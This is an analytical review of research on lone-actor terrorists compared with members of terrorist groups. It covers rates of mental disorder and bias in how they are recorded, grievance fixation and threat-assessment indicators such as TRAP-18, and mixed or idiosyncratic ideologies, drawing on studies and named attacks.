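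Geography may have worsened the imbalance in *A False Dichotomy*. Its lone attackers all offended in the United States or Europe since 1990. Sarma and colleagues list its group members as coming from inside and outside the United States and give no period. Western news archives probably contain very little about the medical history of a militant who was active in another part of the world decades ago.

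Comparing lone political attackers with other people who kill in public on their own holds publicity roughly constant. Horgan and colleagues compared 71 American lone actors with 115 solo mass murderers, and Capellan and colleagues compared 47 ideological mass shooters with 272 others. The odds ratios for mental disorder were around 0.7, and neither difference was statistically significant. Lone political attackers therefore resemble other notorious killers in this respect. This similarity could arise because people with disorders are more likely to attack alone, or because heavy press coverage reveals a disorder in about a third of any group that receives it.

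Trials could add to the imbalance in recorded disorders between lone attackers and group members. A lawyer defending a lone attacker has a reason to commission a psychiatric report, because a disorder may reduce the sentence. A committed member of an organisation may refuse to let a lawyer present his cause as a symptom. Duits and colleagues note that forensic assessors often lack information because suspects and convicts withhold it.

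The best-known sample of this kind doesn't suggest that defence lawyers uncover much disorder among group members. Lyons and Harbinson, both mental health professionals, assessed 47 people charged with murder in political violence in Northern Ireland between 1974 and 1984, all at the request of the defence. Even in this sample, they concluded that political killers were less likely to have a mental disorder than non-political ones. It isn't clear who had referred the non-political killers, and the paper reports a disorder in 60 of them when there were only 59.

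### Disorders that came later, and people who never attacked

A lifetime history can include illness that began in hiding, in combat or in prison. Sarma and colleagues give the example of foreign fighters whom clinicians assess for post-traumatic stress disorder only after they return from a war. The disorder may be severe, but it can't explain why they went.

In nine samples, totalling 335 people, researchers counted only difficulties that began before the person joined a group or was detected by the authorities. The pooled rate was 27.8%, with an interval of 20.9% to 35.9%. This is close to the rate for all samples, so difficulties that began later don't seem to inflate the lifetime figures much. However, nearly all these studies used the date of detection, so their counts could include difficulties that began after a person joined a group but before he was arrested.

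If anything, late onset of mental disorder should make the gap between lone actors and group members look smaller. People in organisations often spend years in danger before anyone assesses them, which would raise the rate of disorder among group members.

Age has the opposite effect. The far-right lone killers whom Gruenewald and colleagues studied were 35 on average and the other killers were 27, so the lone killers had had eight more years in which to develop a disorder or receive a diagnosis. That could hardly explain the whole gap between 7.6% and 40.4%, but it must account for part of it.

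The legal definition of terrorism also distorts the pooled comparison. Someone can become a terrorist offender by joining an organisation, recruiting for it or sending it money. Of the 166 offenders in the study by Duits and colleagues, 66 had convictions for participating in a terrorist organisation and 19 for financing terrorism. A lone actor has no organisation to join, so he usually enters the data by attacking or planning to attack. The pooled figures therefore partly compare attackers with supporters, and these two groups may differ in mental health for reasons unrelated to acting alone.

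The way the data are collected can't be the main explanation, because the difference is also large in studies that avoid the problem. Gruenewald and colleagues compared lone killers with other killers, and Kenyon and colleagues compared only people who had taken part in attacks.

Officials and researchers also use judgement in deciding which cases to count. If the police decide that a confused man with a knife is a psychiatric case and not a terrorist, he may never enter a terrorism database, and the recorded rate of mental illness among lone actors will be too low. Other choices could raise that rate. In one study, Joel Capellan counted a mass shooter as ideological if he held extremist beliefs, even when the shooting had no ideological motive. The pooled data can't show which effect is larger.

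### What restricted files and interviews add

Researchers who can interview offenders or read restricted files depend much less on reporters. Sarma and colleagues found a rate of difficulties of 39.1% (28.9% to 50.4%) in the nine samples that used closed sources or interviews, and 21.2% (16.5% to 28.1%) in the 28 that used open sources. If the underlying populations were alike, researchers using open sources would be detecting only a little over half of the difficulties found through closed sources or interviews.

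Several of the closed-source samples consisted of lone actors, so the 39.1% isn't a rate for group members. One of these samples comes from *What Do Closed Source Data Tell Us About Lone Actor Terrorist Behavior?* (Gill, Corner and colleagues, 2022), a study of lone actors in the United Kingdom. Police analysts coded data files, intelligence reports, interviews with case officers and, where they existed, psychological reports. Without a psychological report, even a police file may contain nothing about someone's mental health. Sarma and colleagues compared sources and types of attacker separately, so they give no figure for the difference between lone actors and others within closed sources alone.

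The reviewers also rated 50 of the 51 papers they could fully assess as having a high risk of bias. The standard was demanding, since a paper received this rating if it failed any item on a ten-item checklist. But the failures were often relevant to this question. In 34 papers, the researchers had not checked whether people with missing information differed from the rest.

Only the paper by Duits and colleagues was rated as low risk. The jihadist offenders it studied had mostly acted with other people, and psychiatrists or psychologists had examined about two-thirds of them. The Dutch reports were for the trial court, while those from the other countries concerned conditional release, so defence lawyers can't have requested all of them. About seven in ten of the examined offenders who had acted with others had symptoms or traits of a disorder.

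Roughly 45% of people who acted with others would have had symptoms or traits of a disorder, far more than 3.4%, even if nobody without a report had any symptoms. This estimate assumes that reports were as common for people who acted with others as for the whole sample.

That percentage isn't directly comparable with Corner and Gill's. Symptoms and traits were about one and a half times as common as full disorders in this sample, and Duits and colleagues suggest that their broad definition may explain why their results differ from earlier ones. The "with others" category was also broad. It included anyone whose file named another person involved in the crime, even if he had carried out the attack by himself under an organisation's direction. Some of these offenders were therefore solo actors, and others may have belonged to dyads. Still, definitions alone seem unlikely to explain the gap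 between 3.4% and 45%. Researchers using public sources have very probably missed a great deal of disorder among group members.

### Could uneven recording produce the whole gap?

Suppose that 35% of lone attackers and 35% of group members had a mental disorder. Suppose also that public sources mentioned the disorder for 90% of the lone attackers who had one, but only 10% of the group members who did. The recorded rates would be:

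- lone attackers: 35% × 0.90 = 31.5%
- group members: 35% × 0.10 = 3.5%

These rates are almost the same as those in *A False Dichotomy*, and they give an odds ratio of 12.7 even when there is no real difference. A large odds ratio therefore does not rule out this kind of error.

The same arithmetic can also estimate the true rates from the published ones. The table below assumes that sources recorded 90% of the cases of disorder among Corner and Gill's lone attackers, which would make their true rate 35.4%. The share recorded among group members varies from row to row.

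| Share of group members' disorder recorded | Implied true rate among group members | Implied odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 1.1 |
| 20% | 17% | 2.7 |
| 30% | 11% | 4.3 |
| 50% | 7% | 7.5 |
| 90% | 4% | 14 |

The gap disappears only if sources recorded as little as about 10% of the mental disorder among group members. A share that low is somewhat plausible. If LaFree and colleagues' extremists had the same rate of disorder as the general population, public sources recorded only about 29% of it, even though they were in the United States, where press coverage is good. The share could easily be lower for militants in other countries.

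The stronger objection to the equal-rates theory comes from records that don't depend on the press. Swedish hospital registers also show more disorder among lone actors than among other violent extremists. In England and Wales, Kenyon and colleagues used the same type of professional report for every attacker and still found disorder in 57% of lone actors and 10% of group members. For the true rates to be equal, assessors would have had to miss a group member's disorder more than four times as often as they recorded it, even if they missed none among the lone actors. Some assessors may have looked harder for illness in people who attacked alone, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

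Those reports also suggest that uneven recording explains part of the difference. The English and Welsh rate is 1.8 times Corner and Gill's for lone actors and about three times theirs for group members. Better records would produce this pattern if public sources had missed more disorder among group members than among lone actors, although the wider definition in the English and Welsh study may also have contributed.

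If public sources recorded about 17% of the disorder among Corner and Gill's group members, the true rate would be 20%, almost the same as the pooled rate for samples other than lone actors. The odds ratio would then be about 2.2, which matches the pooled result. The odds ratio from the English and Welsh reports, which use a wider definition, is 11.7. The true odds ratio for mental disorder is probably between 2.2 and 11.7, so Corner and Gill's 13.49 probably overestimates a real difference.

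## What is grievance fixation, and does it set lone attackers apart?

A diagnosis reveals little about what preoccupied an attacker. Many descriptions of lone attackers portray a man fixated on a grievance. Threat assessment specialists, who judge which people of concern may turn violent, look for such fixation as a warning sign, and some consider it typical of people who attack alone.

In September 2001, a 57-year-old salesman took an assault rifle, a shotgun and handguns into the regional assembly in Zug, Switzerland. He killed 14 people and then himself, but the transport official he had come for was unhurt. He had previously waged a long campaign of letters, leaflets and court cases. James, Mullen and colleagues (2007), in *The role of mental disorder in attacks on European politicians 1990–2004*, classify him as fixated and call him a "querulant", a pathologically persistent complainant.

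Mullen, James and the forensic psychologist Reid Meloy helped develop the concept of fixation by studying people who pursued public figures. *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* (Guldimann and Meloy, 2020) distinguishes fixation from ordinary commitment by the decline it causes in a person's social life and work. A campaigner can think about animal rights every day and still keep a job and friends who eat meat, while a fixated person gives up such things for the cause. A fixated person's opinions also tend to become angrier and more strident, according to *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs* (Kristinsdottir, Freestone and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on extreme beliefs.

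James and colleagues add the condition that fixated people pursue their cause in isolation and have never belonged to a like-minded group. If isolation is part of the definition, a committed member of an organisation can't be fixated, and lone attackers will be more fixated than group members whatever the evidence. Guldimann and Meloy's definition doesn't require isolation, so it allows a fairer comparison between the two.

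### Delusion, obsession and extreme overvalued belief

Some forensic psychiatrists distinguish three states of mind that can produce a fixation. Kristinsdottir and colleagues' review describes them as follows:

- A delusion is a false belief that other people in the person's culture don't share and that no evidence can shift. It usually begins suddenly, and hallucinations often accompany it.
- An obsession is an unwanted thought, image or urge that keeps returning. The person finds it distressing or shameful and tries to suppress it.
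- An extreme overvalued belief is a rigid, simplistic belief that other people do share. The person cherishes and defends it, and it grows more intense over time, often because of a personal grievance.

The German psychiatrist Carl Wernicke described overvalued ideas in the late nineteenth century and argued that they were not a form of insanity. The older everyday word for someone with such an idea was "fanatic".

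The case of Anders Breivik shows how hard it can be to tell a delusion from an extreme overvalued belief. As McCauley, Moskalenko and Van Son (2013) recount in *Characteristics of Lone-Wolf Violent Offenders*, examiners first declared him schizophrenic and psychotic, or out of touch with reality. Other examiners then diagnosed him with narcissistic personality disorder. The court held him responsible for the murders and sentenced him to preventive detention for at least ten years.

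The dispute depended on whether anyone else shared Breivik's beliefs. According to Rahman's *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs* (2018), the court concluded that Breivik's views were not delusions because other right-wing groups in Norway shared them. Rahman says the first team was wrong. But he is a party to the argument, since he and two other psychiatrists introduced the term "extreme overvalued belief" in their analysis of this case.

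Both reports would put Breivik among the attackers with a mental disorder, because a personality disorder counts as one. Both are also compatible with fixation. The two teams disagreed about what caused his preoccupation, and that disagreement matters a great deal to a court but much less to someone counting fixated attackers.

Critics call the new term too broad and say that clinicians can recognise such a belief only after a crime. The internet has also weakened the test of whether others share a belief, because someone with a very strange idea can now find thousands of people who agree. The American diagnostic manual defines an overvalued idea as a belief that the person's culture or subculture does not share, but the World Health Organization's manual allows for conventional religious or political content if the idea takes over the person's life. Preliminary evidence suggests that forensic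 psychiatrists can tell the three states apart given clear definitions, but coders working from newspaper reports probably could not.

### Attacks on public figures

Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil ran the Exceptional Case Study Project for the US Secret Service. They examined all 83 people known to have attacked a prominent person in the United States, or to have approached one intending to attack, between 1949 and 1996. About three-quarters had acted alone.

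Few of the 83 had political aims in the usual sense. Good Authority, a political science site, quotes Fein and Vossekuil's finding that among those who acted alone, only Sirhan Sirhan, who killed Robert Kennedy in 1968, might have had a mainly political motive. But according to Reason's *Just Your Typical Would-Be Assassin*, more than a quarter had a history of interest in militant or radical organisations and beliefs. Fewer than half of those who targeted public officials or figures had symptoms of mental illness at the time, and Fein and Vossekuil concluded that a focus on mental illness might not help prevent assassinations.

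James and colleagues disagreed after studying 24 attacks on elected politicians in Western Europe between 1990 and 2004. They classified 13 of the attackers as fixated, though elsewhere in the paper they put the number at 12. All 13 had a mental disorder, and at least nine were psychotic at the time. Another nine had extreme but coherent political aims that they shared with other people, and none of the nine had a known disorder. The remaining two had no clear motive.

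The fixated attackers were more likely to kill or seriously injure someone. They were also more likely to have given some warning, often in disordered letters they had been sending for years. James and colleagues argue that mental health services could have treated many of them before they attacked anyone.

Such a perfect split between ill, fixated attackers and healthy, political ones is suspicious. James and colleagues had psychiatric assessments for only 12 of the 24 cases, and where public records didn't mention a disorder, they assumed there was none. They also don't describe any safeguard against coders reading an attacker's motive as personal because they knew he was ill. The man who shot at the French president Jacques Chirac in 2002 was a known neo-Nazi with a record of violent activity, and the experts at his trial disagreed about his diagnosis. James and colleagues put him among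 the fixated, but they acknowledge that they had to infer his motive, and another team might have classified him as political.

The same researchers also examined 23 attacks on members of the British royal family between 1778 and 1994. Eleven of the attackers (48%) were psychotic at the time, and four more had some history of mental disorder. Nine had stalked their victims. Many seem to have been fixated on them, but there is no count of fixated attackers to compare with the European figure.

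The studies found similar rates of mental illness: psychosis in 48% of the royal attackers and 42% of the attackers of European politicians, and symptoms of mental illness in fewer than half of the Americans who targeted officials or public figures. The researchers disagree mostly about how to use these figures. Fein and Vossekuil wanted to help bodyguards pick out an assassin among thousands of people who write strange letters, and mental illness is too common among the letter-writers to help much with that. James and colleagues wanted to get the letter-writers treated, whether or not any of them was dangerous.

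Neither project can show whether fixation distinguishes lone attackers from group members. James and colleagues excluded terrorist organisations, including the Basque group ETA, which had killed 11 politicians since 1990. All but one of their attackers acted alone, so they compared fixated lone attackers with political ones. But someone can attack a politician alone without being fixated, as at least eight of the 24 appear to have done.

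### What assassins and school attackers shared

McCauley, Moskalenko and Van Son looked for the characteristics of lone terrorists indirectly, by comparing two other kinds of attacker who mostly act alone. One sample was the 83 people from the Exceptional Case Study Project, whom they call assassins although most never injured anyone. The other was 41 people who attacked American schools between 1974 and 2000. The samples differed greatly in age, education and criminal record, so any traits they shared were unlikely to be a by-product of their stage of life.

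McCauley and colleagues found four shared characteristics:

| | School attackers | Assassins |
|---|---|---|
| Grievance | 81% | 67% |
| Depression or despair | 78% | 44% |
| Personal crisis ("unfreezing") | 98% | almost half |
| Weapons use outside the military | 63% | 71% |

"Unfreezing" is the loss of the relationships and routines that keep a person's life stable, such as through bereavement, divorce or job loss. It leaves a person with less to lose, though it doesn't give them a reason to kill. The rates of weapons use are high even for the United States, where 27% of people in national surveys owned a gun and 43% had one in the household.

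Some of the percentages are less certain than they appear. The original report on school attackers put depression at 61%, but McCauley and colleagues raised it to 78% because 78% had thought about or attempted suicide. They also had no data on individuals, so they couldn't tell whether the same people had all four characteristics or different people had one or two each. About a quarter of each sample had help from someone else, and the study had no sample of group terrorists for comparison. McCauley and colleagues therefore offer the four characteristics as hypotheses to test.

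Having a grievance is also much milder than being fixated on one. The coders recorded whether a person felt wronged, but not whether the feeling had taken over his life. Grievances are extremely common. McCauley and colleagues cite polls in which tens of thousands of British Muslims regarded the war on terrorism as a war on Islam, while at most a few hundred had turned to violence.

A wish for fame is a rival explanation for some of these attacks. McCauley and colleagues found that 38% of the assassins sought attention or notoriety. Meloy and Molly Amman, an FBI agent, later studied 58 people who attacked American public figures between 1995 and 2015. In Ontic's *Public Figure Attackers in the United States, 1995-2015*, Meloy reports that almost none of them wanted fame.

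### How a private injury becomes a political cause

Joseph Stack flew a small plane into a tax office in Austin, Texas. Brooks and Barry-Walsh (2022), in *Understanding the role of grievance and fixation in lone actor violence*, report that he had been in a series of tax disputes, his marriage had broken down and his company's operations had been suspended. Some of his troubles had nothing to do with the government, but he blamed the tax office.

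Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist who shot fellow soldiers at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009, had a personal and a political grievance, both about the treatment of Muslims. He felt that he suffered discrimination as a Muslim, and he saw the war on terrorism as a war on Islam. The army was about to send him to Afghanistan, where he might have had to fight other Muslims. McCauley and colleagues found no sign that he was depressed, but he had the other three characteristics on their list.

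It is often impossible to say whether a lone attacker's personal or political grievance came first. Ebbrecht and Lindekilde (2023), in *From violent lone-actor types to lone-actor grievance-fueled violence*, conclude from earlier research that lone attackers' motives are best understood as a mixture of political grievance and personal vendetta. They also stress that humiliation alone can't explain the violence, because so many humiliated people never hurt anyone. A humiliation may feel far worse to someone who is narcissistic and believes the world owes him status.

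The FBI's 2019 study of lone offenders examined how common these private injuries were among 52 men who carried out attacks in the United States between 1972 and 2015. Each had to be the main planner and the main attacker, so some may have had help. HSToday, a homeland security news site, reports that individuals such as relatives, friends or romantic partners had rejected 71% of them at some point, and that a group or organisation had rejected or marginalised 40%. At the time of the attack, 54% were neither working nor studying.

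A quarter of the 52 offenders had a psychiatric diagnosis, and in 35% of cases people close to the offender suspected an undiagnosed disorder. The figures for rejection are harder to interpret because, as the FBI researchers accept, rejection may not be unusual. They were more concerned about men who dwelt on their rejections and built them into a larger grievance, but HSToday does not report how many did so.

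Personal grievance is also common in public violence with no political element. Brooks and Barry-Walsh cite a US study in which 79% of active shooters acted on a grievance, and about half of those grievances concerned relationships or treatment at work. They therefore propose grouping terrorists, school attackers and workplace killers who act alone into one category, "lone-actor grievance-fuelled violence". The category is useful for prevention, but it can't be used as evidence that lone attackers are unusually aggrieved, because attackers are included in it largely for having a grievance.

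### Fixation as a warning sign

Threat assessors now use checklists to look for fixation. Meloy developed one of the best known, the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18. The assessor marks each of its 18 indicators as present or absent. Ten are "distal characteristics", long-standing features such as a personal grievance, a mental disorder or a failed career. The other eight are "warning behaviours", which tend to appear closer to an attack.

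Fixation is one of the eight warning behaviours. Others are "pathway" (researching or preparing an attack), "leakage" (telling a third party about the attack) and "identification" (coming to see oneself as a warrior or as the agent of a cause). Assessors are advised to monitor a person who shows only distal characteristics, but a single warning behaviour calls for active steps, such as an interview. There is no total score above which someone counts as dangerous.

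Fixation is common among lone attackers. Guldimann and Meloy describe a study by Meloy and Gill in which at least 77% of 111 lone actors in the United States and Europe showed it. Kristinsdottir, Ebner and Whitehouse (2025), in *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs and Identities*, cite a similar figure of 81% from a retrospective review of 377 targeted attacks. Neither figure comes with a rate for group members, so they don't show whether fixation sets lone attackers apart. Hindsight may also have raised both figures, because someone's earlier interest in a cause is likely to look like fixation after they have killed for it.

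Meloy and Gill also compared 67 lone actors who carried out their attacks to 44 whom the police stopped. The successful attackers were more often fixated. One possible reason is that fixated people withdraw from others, so fewer people might notice a plot. Another is that reporters investigate completed attacks more thoroughly than foiled ones and find more signs of fixation.

Fixation is much less useful for telling who will attack. In a 2019 study, Meloy and colleagues compared 33 attackers in North America with 23 people who had worried the authorities but never attacked. Eight indicators distinguished the two groups, and fixation was not one of them. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* (2026), which Meloy co-wrote, lists four warning behaviours that have distinguished attackers from non-attackers in several studies: pathway, identification, "energy burst" (a surge of activity related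 to the target) and "last resort" (a sense that violence is now necessary and urgent). Fixation is also missing from this list.

Fixation seems to be common both among attackers and among people who merely alarm the police. Guldimann and Meloy suggest that the dangerous moment may be the shift from fixation to identification, when what a person constantly thinks about becomes his identity. James and colleagues point out that even among people with delusions about public figures, the vast majority never act on them.

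### Are group members any less fixated?

Only one study in this literature appears to have applied the same fixation measure to people who attacked alone and people who attacked together. In 2015, Meloy and three colleagues used the TRAP-18 to assess 22 people who had carried out terrorist attacks in Europe since 1980, 15 of them alone and seven as members of small cells. According to Guldimann and Meloy, the two groups did not differ significantly in fixation. More than 70% of each group had a personal grievance combined with moral outrage on behalf of others.

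Only one indicator, a history of criminal violence, differed significantly, and all seven cell members had it. With 18 indicators and the usual 5% threshold, about one would differ by chance even if the two kinds of attacker were identical.

This result is weak evidence that the groups are alike, because the sample was so small. Suppose 12 of the 15 lone attackers (80%) and 3 of the 7 cell members (43%) had been fixated. Even with that large gap, a standard test for small samples (Fisher's exact test) gives a probability of about 14% that chance alone would produce a result at least this uneven. The study could therefore have missed a difference nearly as wide as some of those reported for mental disorder.

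The seven also poorly represent group members in general. They belonged to autonomous cells, which took no orders from any organisation and could have as few as two people, so some may have been lone dyads. Nobody in the sample was included as a member of a large organisation such as the IRA. Lone attackers may still be more fixated than group members, but there is almost no direct evidence for this so far.

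There is better reason to doubt that personal grievance is unique to lone attackers. McCauley and Moskalenko first identified it as a route to violence in case histories of terrorists, including people who joined groups, and only later looked for it in people who acted alone. In a report to Congress, the FBI and the US Department of Homeland Security (2022) likewise described lone offenders and small groups together, as people moved by ideology, personal grievances or both. The report describes the threat rather than measuring it, but it shows that American investigators don't associate personal grievance only with people who act alone.

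Intense devotion to a cause isn't confined to lone attackers either. Kristinsdottir, Ebner and Whitehouse study "identity fusion", a visceral feeling of being one with a group, which researchers have linked to violence or self-sacrifice among Libyan revolutionary fighters and captured members of the Islamic State. It also appears in the manifestos of terrorists who attacked alone, more strongly than in the writing of non-violent extremists, which suggests that some lone attackers feel they belong to a group that has never heard of them.

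This finding fits poorly with the older view of the fixated person as someone cut off from any like-minded group. Kristinsdottir and colleagues also depart from that view in their review, arguing that a fixation can grow out of beliefs that a whole community shares, such as the QAnon conspiracy theory. Fixation can be collective in the sense that many people can each be pathologically preoccupied with the same idea and can encourage one another. Nobody seems to have tested whether a group can be fixated as a group, beyond the fixations of its individual members.

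The review can't establish how often shared fixations occur. It maps the keywords of 4,968 publications and contains no new data on attackers, and it describes the prevalence of overvalued beliefs as nearly impossible to estimate while researchers define them so differently. Direct comparisons may be so rare partly because the people best able to assess fixation have seldom studied organised groups. In the review's map, psychiatrists and psychologists writing about extreme beliefs mostly connect them with conditions such as depression and schizophrenia, while other social scientists connect them with politics and terrorism.

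Researchers who compare lone attackers with group members will have to decide what counts as decline in a group member's life. A man who leaves his job and family to join an underground cell has narrowed his life as drastically as a lone attacker. But the cell gives him comrades and regular duties, so an assessor looking for a collapse in his social life and work might miss the change. Lone attackers would then appear more fixated even if group members were just as preoccupied.

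## Do lone attackers hold more idiosyncratic ideologies?

Lone attackers have a reputation for making up their own ideologies. *The Enigma of Lone Wolf Terrorism* (Spaaij, 2010) makes the best-known version of this claim, concluding that lone attackers tend to create ideologies that combine personal frustrations with broader political, social or religious aims.

Spaaij concludes that lone attackers tend to combine personal grievances with broader political ideas. He collected 74 cases from 15 countries, but he bases this conclusion on the five he studied in depth. Ted Kaczynski fits it best. His manifesto mixed anarchism with hostility to technology, and he also resented his own social rejection. Spaaij calls Kaczynski's beliefs a "bricolage" of different traditions.

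Yigal Amir, who assassinated the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995, fits the conclusion much less well. He used Jewish religious law to justify the murder, and a small but significant part of the Israeli far right shared his views. David Copeland, who killed three people with bombs in London in 1999, had belonged to the British National Party and then to a small neo-Nazi organisation. Spaaij places both men close to existing movements. He also writes that lone attackers are not ideologically distinctive as a category, because the same causes seem to motivate them and organisations.

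All five men had a mixture of personal and political motives, which is different from having an unusual ideology. A man who kills partly because he is lonely and humiliated may still hold standard white supremacist beliefs.

In *Idiosyncratic Terrorism*, Norris (2020) calls a feature of an attack or attacker idiosyncratic if it is unusual or unexpected for that type of terrorism at that time. He applies the term to ideology, motives, tactics and strategic thinking (what the attacker expects the violence to achieve). An ideology can be idiosyncratic because it is new or because it combines existing ideologies in an unconventional way.

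Brenton Tarrant, who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, shows why the distinction is useful. Norris doesn't consider Tarrant's ideology highly idiosyncratic, since it resembled Anders Breivik's, but Tarrant's strategic thinking was more unusual. He apparently expected a shooting in New Zealand to lead to gun control in the United States so severe that it would start a civil war.

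Norris thinks lone attackers are probably more likely than group members to hold idiosyncratic ideologies, but he gives examples rather than counts. He also finds that such ideologies are common in groups. The Lord's Resistance Army, an African rebel group, combined tribal nationalism, Christianity and its leader's religious visions. The Symbionese Liberation Army, which kidnapped the American heiress Patricia Hearst in 1974, mixed Maoism with a belief that the authorities were about to murder millions of Americans. Some people who later joined it complained that its public statements had made no sense.

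### Why a group needs a shared doctrine

Members of a group have to share its doctrine, even if it isn't sensible. To plan violence together, they must agree on who the enemy is and which targets are legitimate. They also need a doctrine they can teach to recruits and explain to supporters. Neumann (2026) writes in *The New Grey Zone* that terrorist organisations often issued statements arguing that their ideology justified a particular target. A member who wanted to attack someone else would have had to persuade the others.

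Lone attackers don't have to persuade anyone else of their views. Neumann argues that, without an organisation to enforce discipline, they can justify their violence by combining ideas from earlier attackers' manifestos with their own grievances and dislikes. Some lone jihadists, for example, borrow from the Islamic State, al-Qaeda and Hamas at once and ignore the differences between them.

Disagreement over doctrine can break a group apart. *Composite Violent Extremism* (Gartenstein-Ross, Zammit et al., 2023) reports that two neo-Nazi groups, Atomwaffen Division in the United States and National Action in Britain, fractured over the spread of Satanism among their members. Norris describes an Atomwaffen member, Devon Arthurs, who converted to Islam and called himself a "Salafi National Socialist". He murdered two roommates who were also members, and told police they had taunted him for his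 faith. If he had belonged to no group, he could have held the same combination of beliefs without comrades objecting.

This reasoning predicts that group members will hold similar beliefs, but those beliefs could still be unusual. The members of a cult may all share one strange ideology, while lone attackers could each hold a different one.

### The official categories

In 2018 the British government renamed a category in Prevent, its programme for steering people away from terrorism. As Meier (2023), in *‘Salad Bar Extremism’ as White Distraction*, recounts, "unspecified" became "mixed, unclear, or unstable". Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues quote the programme's definitions:

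- *Mixed* means that the person combines elements of several ideologies.
- *Unstable* means that the person shifts from one ideology to another.
- *Unclear* means that the person has no coherent ideology but may still be vulnerable to being drawn into terrorism.

The category therefore includes people with several ideologies and people with none. Britain has a separate category for people considered vulnerable but with no ideology or terrorism risk. VOX-Pol's *Critical Reflexions on “Composite”, “Fused”, or “Mixed, Unclear and Unstable” Extremist Ideologies* puts about 2,500 of the 6,800 Prevent referrals in the year to March 2023 in that group. A referral means someone was worried about a person, not that the person has done anything violent.

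Officials elsewhere have similar trouble. Christopher Wray, then FBI director, spoke of "salad bar" extremism, and New Zealand has adopted a version of the British label. NZSIS, New Zealand's intelligence service, says in its 2026 assessment, *New Zealand's Security Threat Environment*, that cases that fit no distinct ideological category are commonplace, but that identity and faith are still the most common bases for violent extremism there.

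Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues proposed "composite violent extremism" because they thought the existing labels lumped different things together. They divide it into four types:

| Type | What the person believes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Various prejudices and grievances that don't form an ideology | A gunman in Oregon who wrote of hating everyone and everything |
| Mixed | Two or more recognisable ideologies | A French teenager drawn to both jihadism and neo-Nazism |
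| Fused | One core ideology with other, unrelated sentiments | A British neo-Nazi who was also interested in Satanism |
| Convergent | One ideology, but the person helps a movement with a different one | Two American anti-government extremists who tried to support Hamas |

They looked through hundreds of cases since 2010 and found 94 that seemed to qualify. After closer study they dropped 67 and later added one, which left 28. Some of the 67 had beliefs that fitted a single ideology. In others, a court or the police had attributed the violence mainly to mental illness, or there was too little information. Because they excluded cases attributed mainly to mental illness, the 28 cases can't show whether people with a disorder are more likely to hold composite beliefs.

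Of the 28 cases, nearly three times as many date from 2017 to 2022 as from 2010 to 2016. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues think the increase is probably real, though they accept that officials have also become better at spotting such cases.

The newest label is "nihilistic violent extremism", which the FBI uses for violence that stems mainly from hatred of society and a wish to make it collapse. PERIL, an American laboratory that studies extremism, keeps a public tracker of such cases. Its *Beyond Sadistic Exploitation* (2026) counts 210 plots and attacks in 33 countries since 2014, about half of them foiled plots. There were eight in 2023, 24 in 2024, 36 in 2025 and 69 in 2026 up to 16 November. Some of the rise may come from investigators and reporters looking harder for these cases now that they have a name.

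The median age of these perpetrators is 18 in the United States and 16 elsewhere, and about 70% of the cases involved a school as the target. In 131 of the 210 cases (62%), there is evidence that the perpetrator venerated an earlier attacker, and 88 perpetrators cite the 1999 attack at Columbine High School. They may have no political programme, but many of them admire the same two Columbine killers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each has developed a private ideology.

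Neumann objects to the word "nihilistic". Most definitions of terrorism require a political or ideological motive, so terrorism can't be without ideology. He also thinks the attackers do have political ideas, but fragmented ones. Lawfare criticises the label because it finds no solid basis for treating the networks involved as a single category, beyond their overlapping online activity and their attraction to serious harm.

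### Violence first, or missing information?

Two commentaries published in November 2026 explain these muddled beliefs very differently. *Beyond the salad bar* (Yeo, 2026) examines the first three youth cases of this kind in Singapore, along with recent events in Indonesia and the Philippines. The young people mixed Islamist, far-right and far-left ideas with those of incels ("involuntary celibates"), an online milieu of men who blame women for their lack of a partner. They were also deeply involved in the True Crime Community, an online subculture in which some members glorify mass killers.

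Yeo proposes a sequence in which the violence comes first:

1. The young person feels that he no longer matters, often after bullying or romantic rejection, and wants to matter again.
2. Nihilistic online communities present violence as the way to do it.
3. He picks pieces of various ideologies to justify the violence that already attracts him.

If Yeo is right, arguing with such people about ideology will achieve little, because it isn't what drew them to violence. At least one European case fits this explanation. The French teenager in the table told investigators that she had adopted jihadism and neo-Nazism to "justify" her "fascination with violent death".

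Other cases fit less well. Lindsay Souvannarath, who plotted with another person to attack a shopping mall in Canada in 2015, said she became a neo-Nazi after meeting an artist in an online art community, and became obsessed with Columbine while researching a short story. By her account, she came across both by chance and did not choose either to excuse a plan she already had.

The violence-first sequence may also not be specific to people with mixed beliefs. Security officials in six European countries told Neumann that radicalisation now often takes weeks instead of months. Young jihadists in particular seem to turn to violence without first spending long on religious doctrine. If so, an early attraction to violence can't by itself explain why some people mix ideologies and others adopt just one.

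In *Mixed, unclear, unstable extremism*, Tibby (2026) draws on a 2025 study and writes from within the New Zealand Police. He found no shared motive or uniform pattern of behaviour among the people police had placed in the mixed, unclear, unstable category. More than half left the category within twelve months as new details emerged. Tibby concludes that the label is mainly an administrative tool for dealing with people whose conduct requires police attention but who don't present a coherent extremist threat.

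A person can look ideologically mixed when a file is opened because the officer knows little about him. The officer may have only a worried call from a school and a few screenshots, which could include a swastika and an Islamic State video. A year later, the officer may know that he is a committed neo-Nazi who watches the videos for the violence, or that he has no extremist beliefs and was trying to shock his classmates.

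Yeo's sequence implies a common motive, and Tibby found none. They could both be right if Yeo has described one kind of person among several who receive the label. His cases are few and attracted attention because of their mixed beliefs. Tibby's evidence is better for judging the whole category, since the police followed what happened to the people in it. But those people were under assessment, and investigators usually learn far more about someone who has carried out an attack, so reclassification is probably less common among attackers.

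Unknown motives are still a problem in research on lone attackers. Spaaij could not establish a motive in 30 of his 74 cases. If a researcher classified all 30 as "unclear", lone attackers' ideologies would look much less coherent than the evidence warrants.

### Southport and San Diego

Axel Rudakubana, the Southport killer, attacked alone. *Extremely Confused*, a report by the British think tank Policy Exchange on a government review of extremism policy, describes him as having an interest in violence but no obvious ideological or political motivation. Nobody has shown that he had an ideology, so he should not be counted as an attacker with an idiosyncratic one. Policy Exchange argues that the police should have been able to act against him sooner without having to label him an extremist, and it sees a case for a separate, "non-extremist" version of Prevent for people like him. Tibby similarly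 asks whether counter-terrorism authorities should be handling such people.

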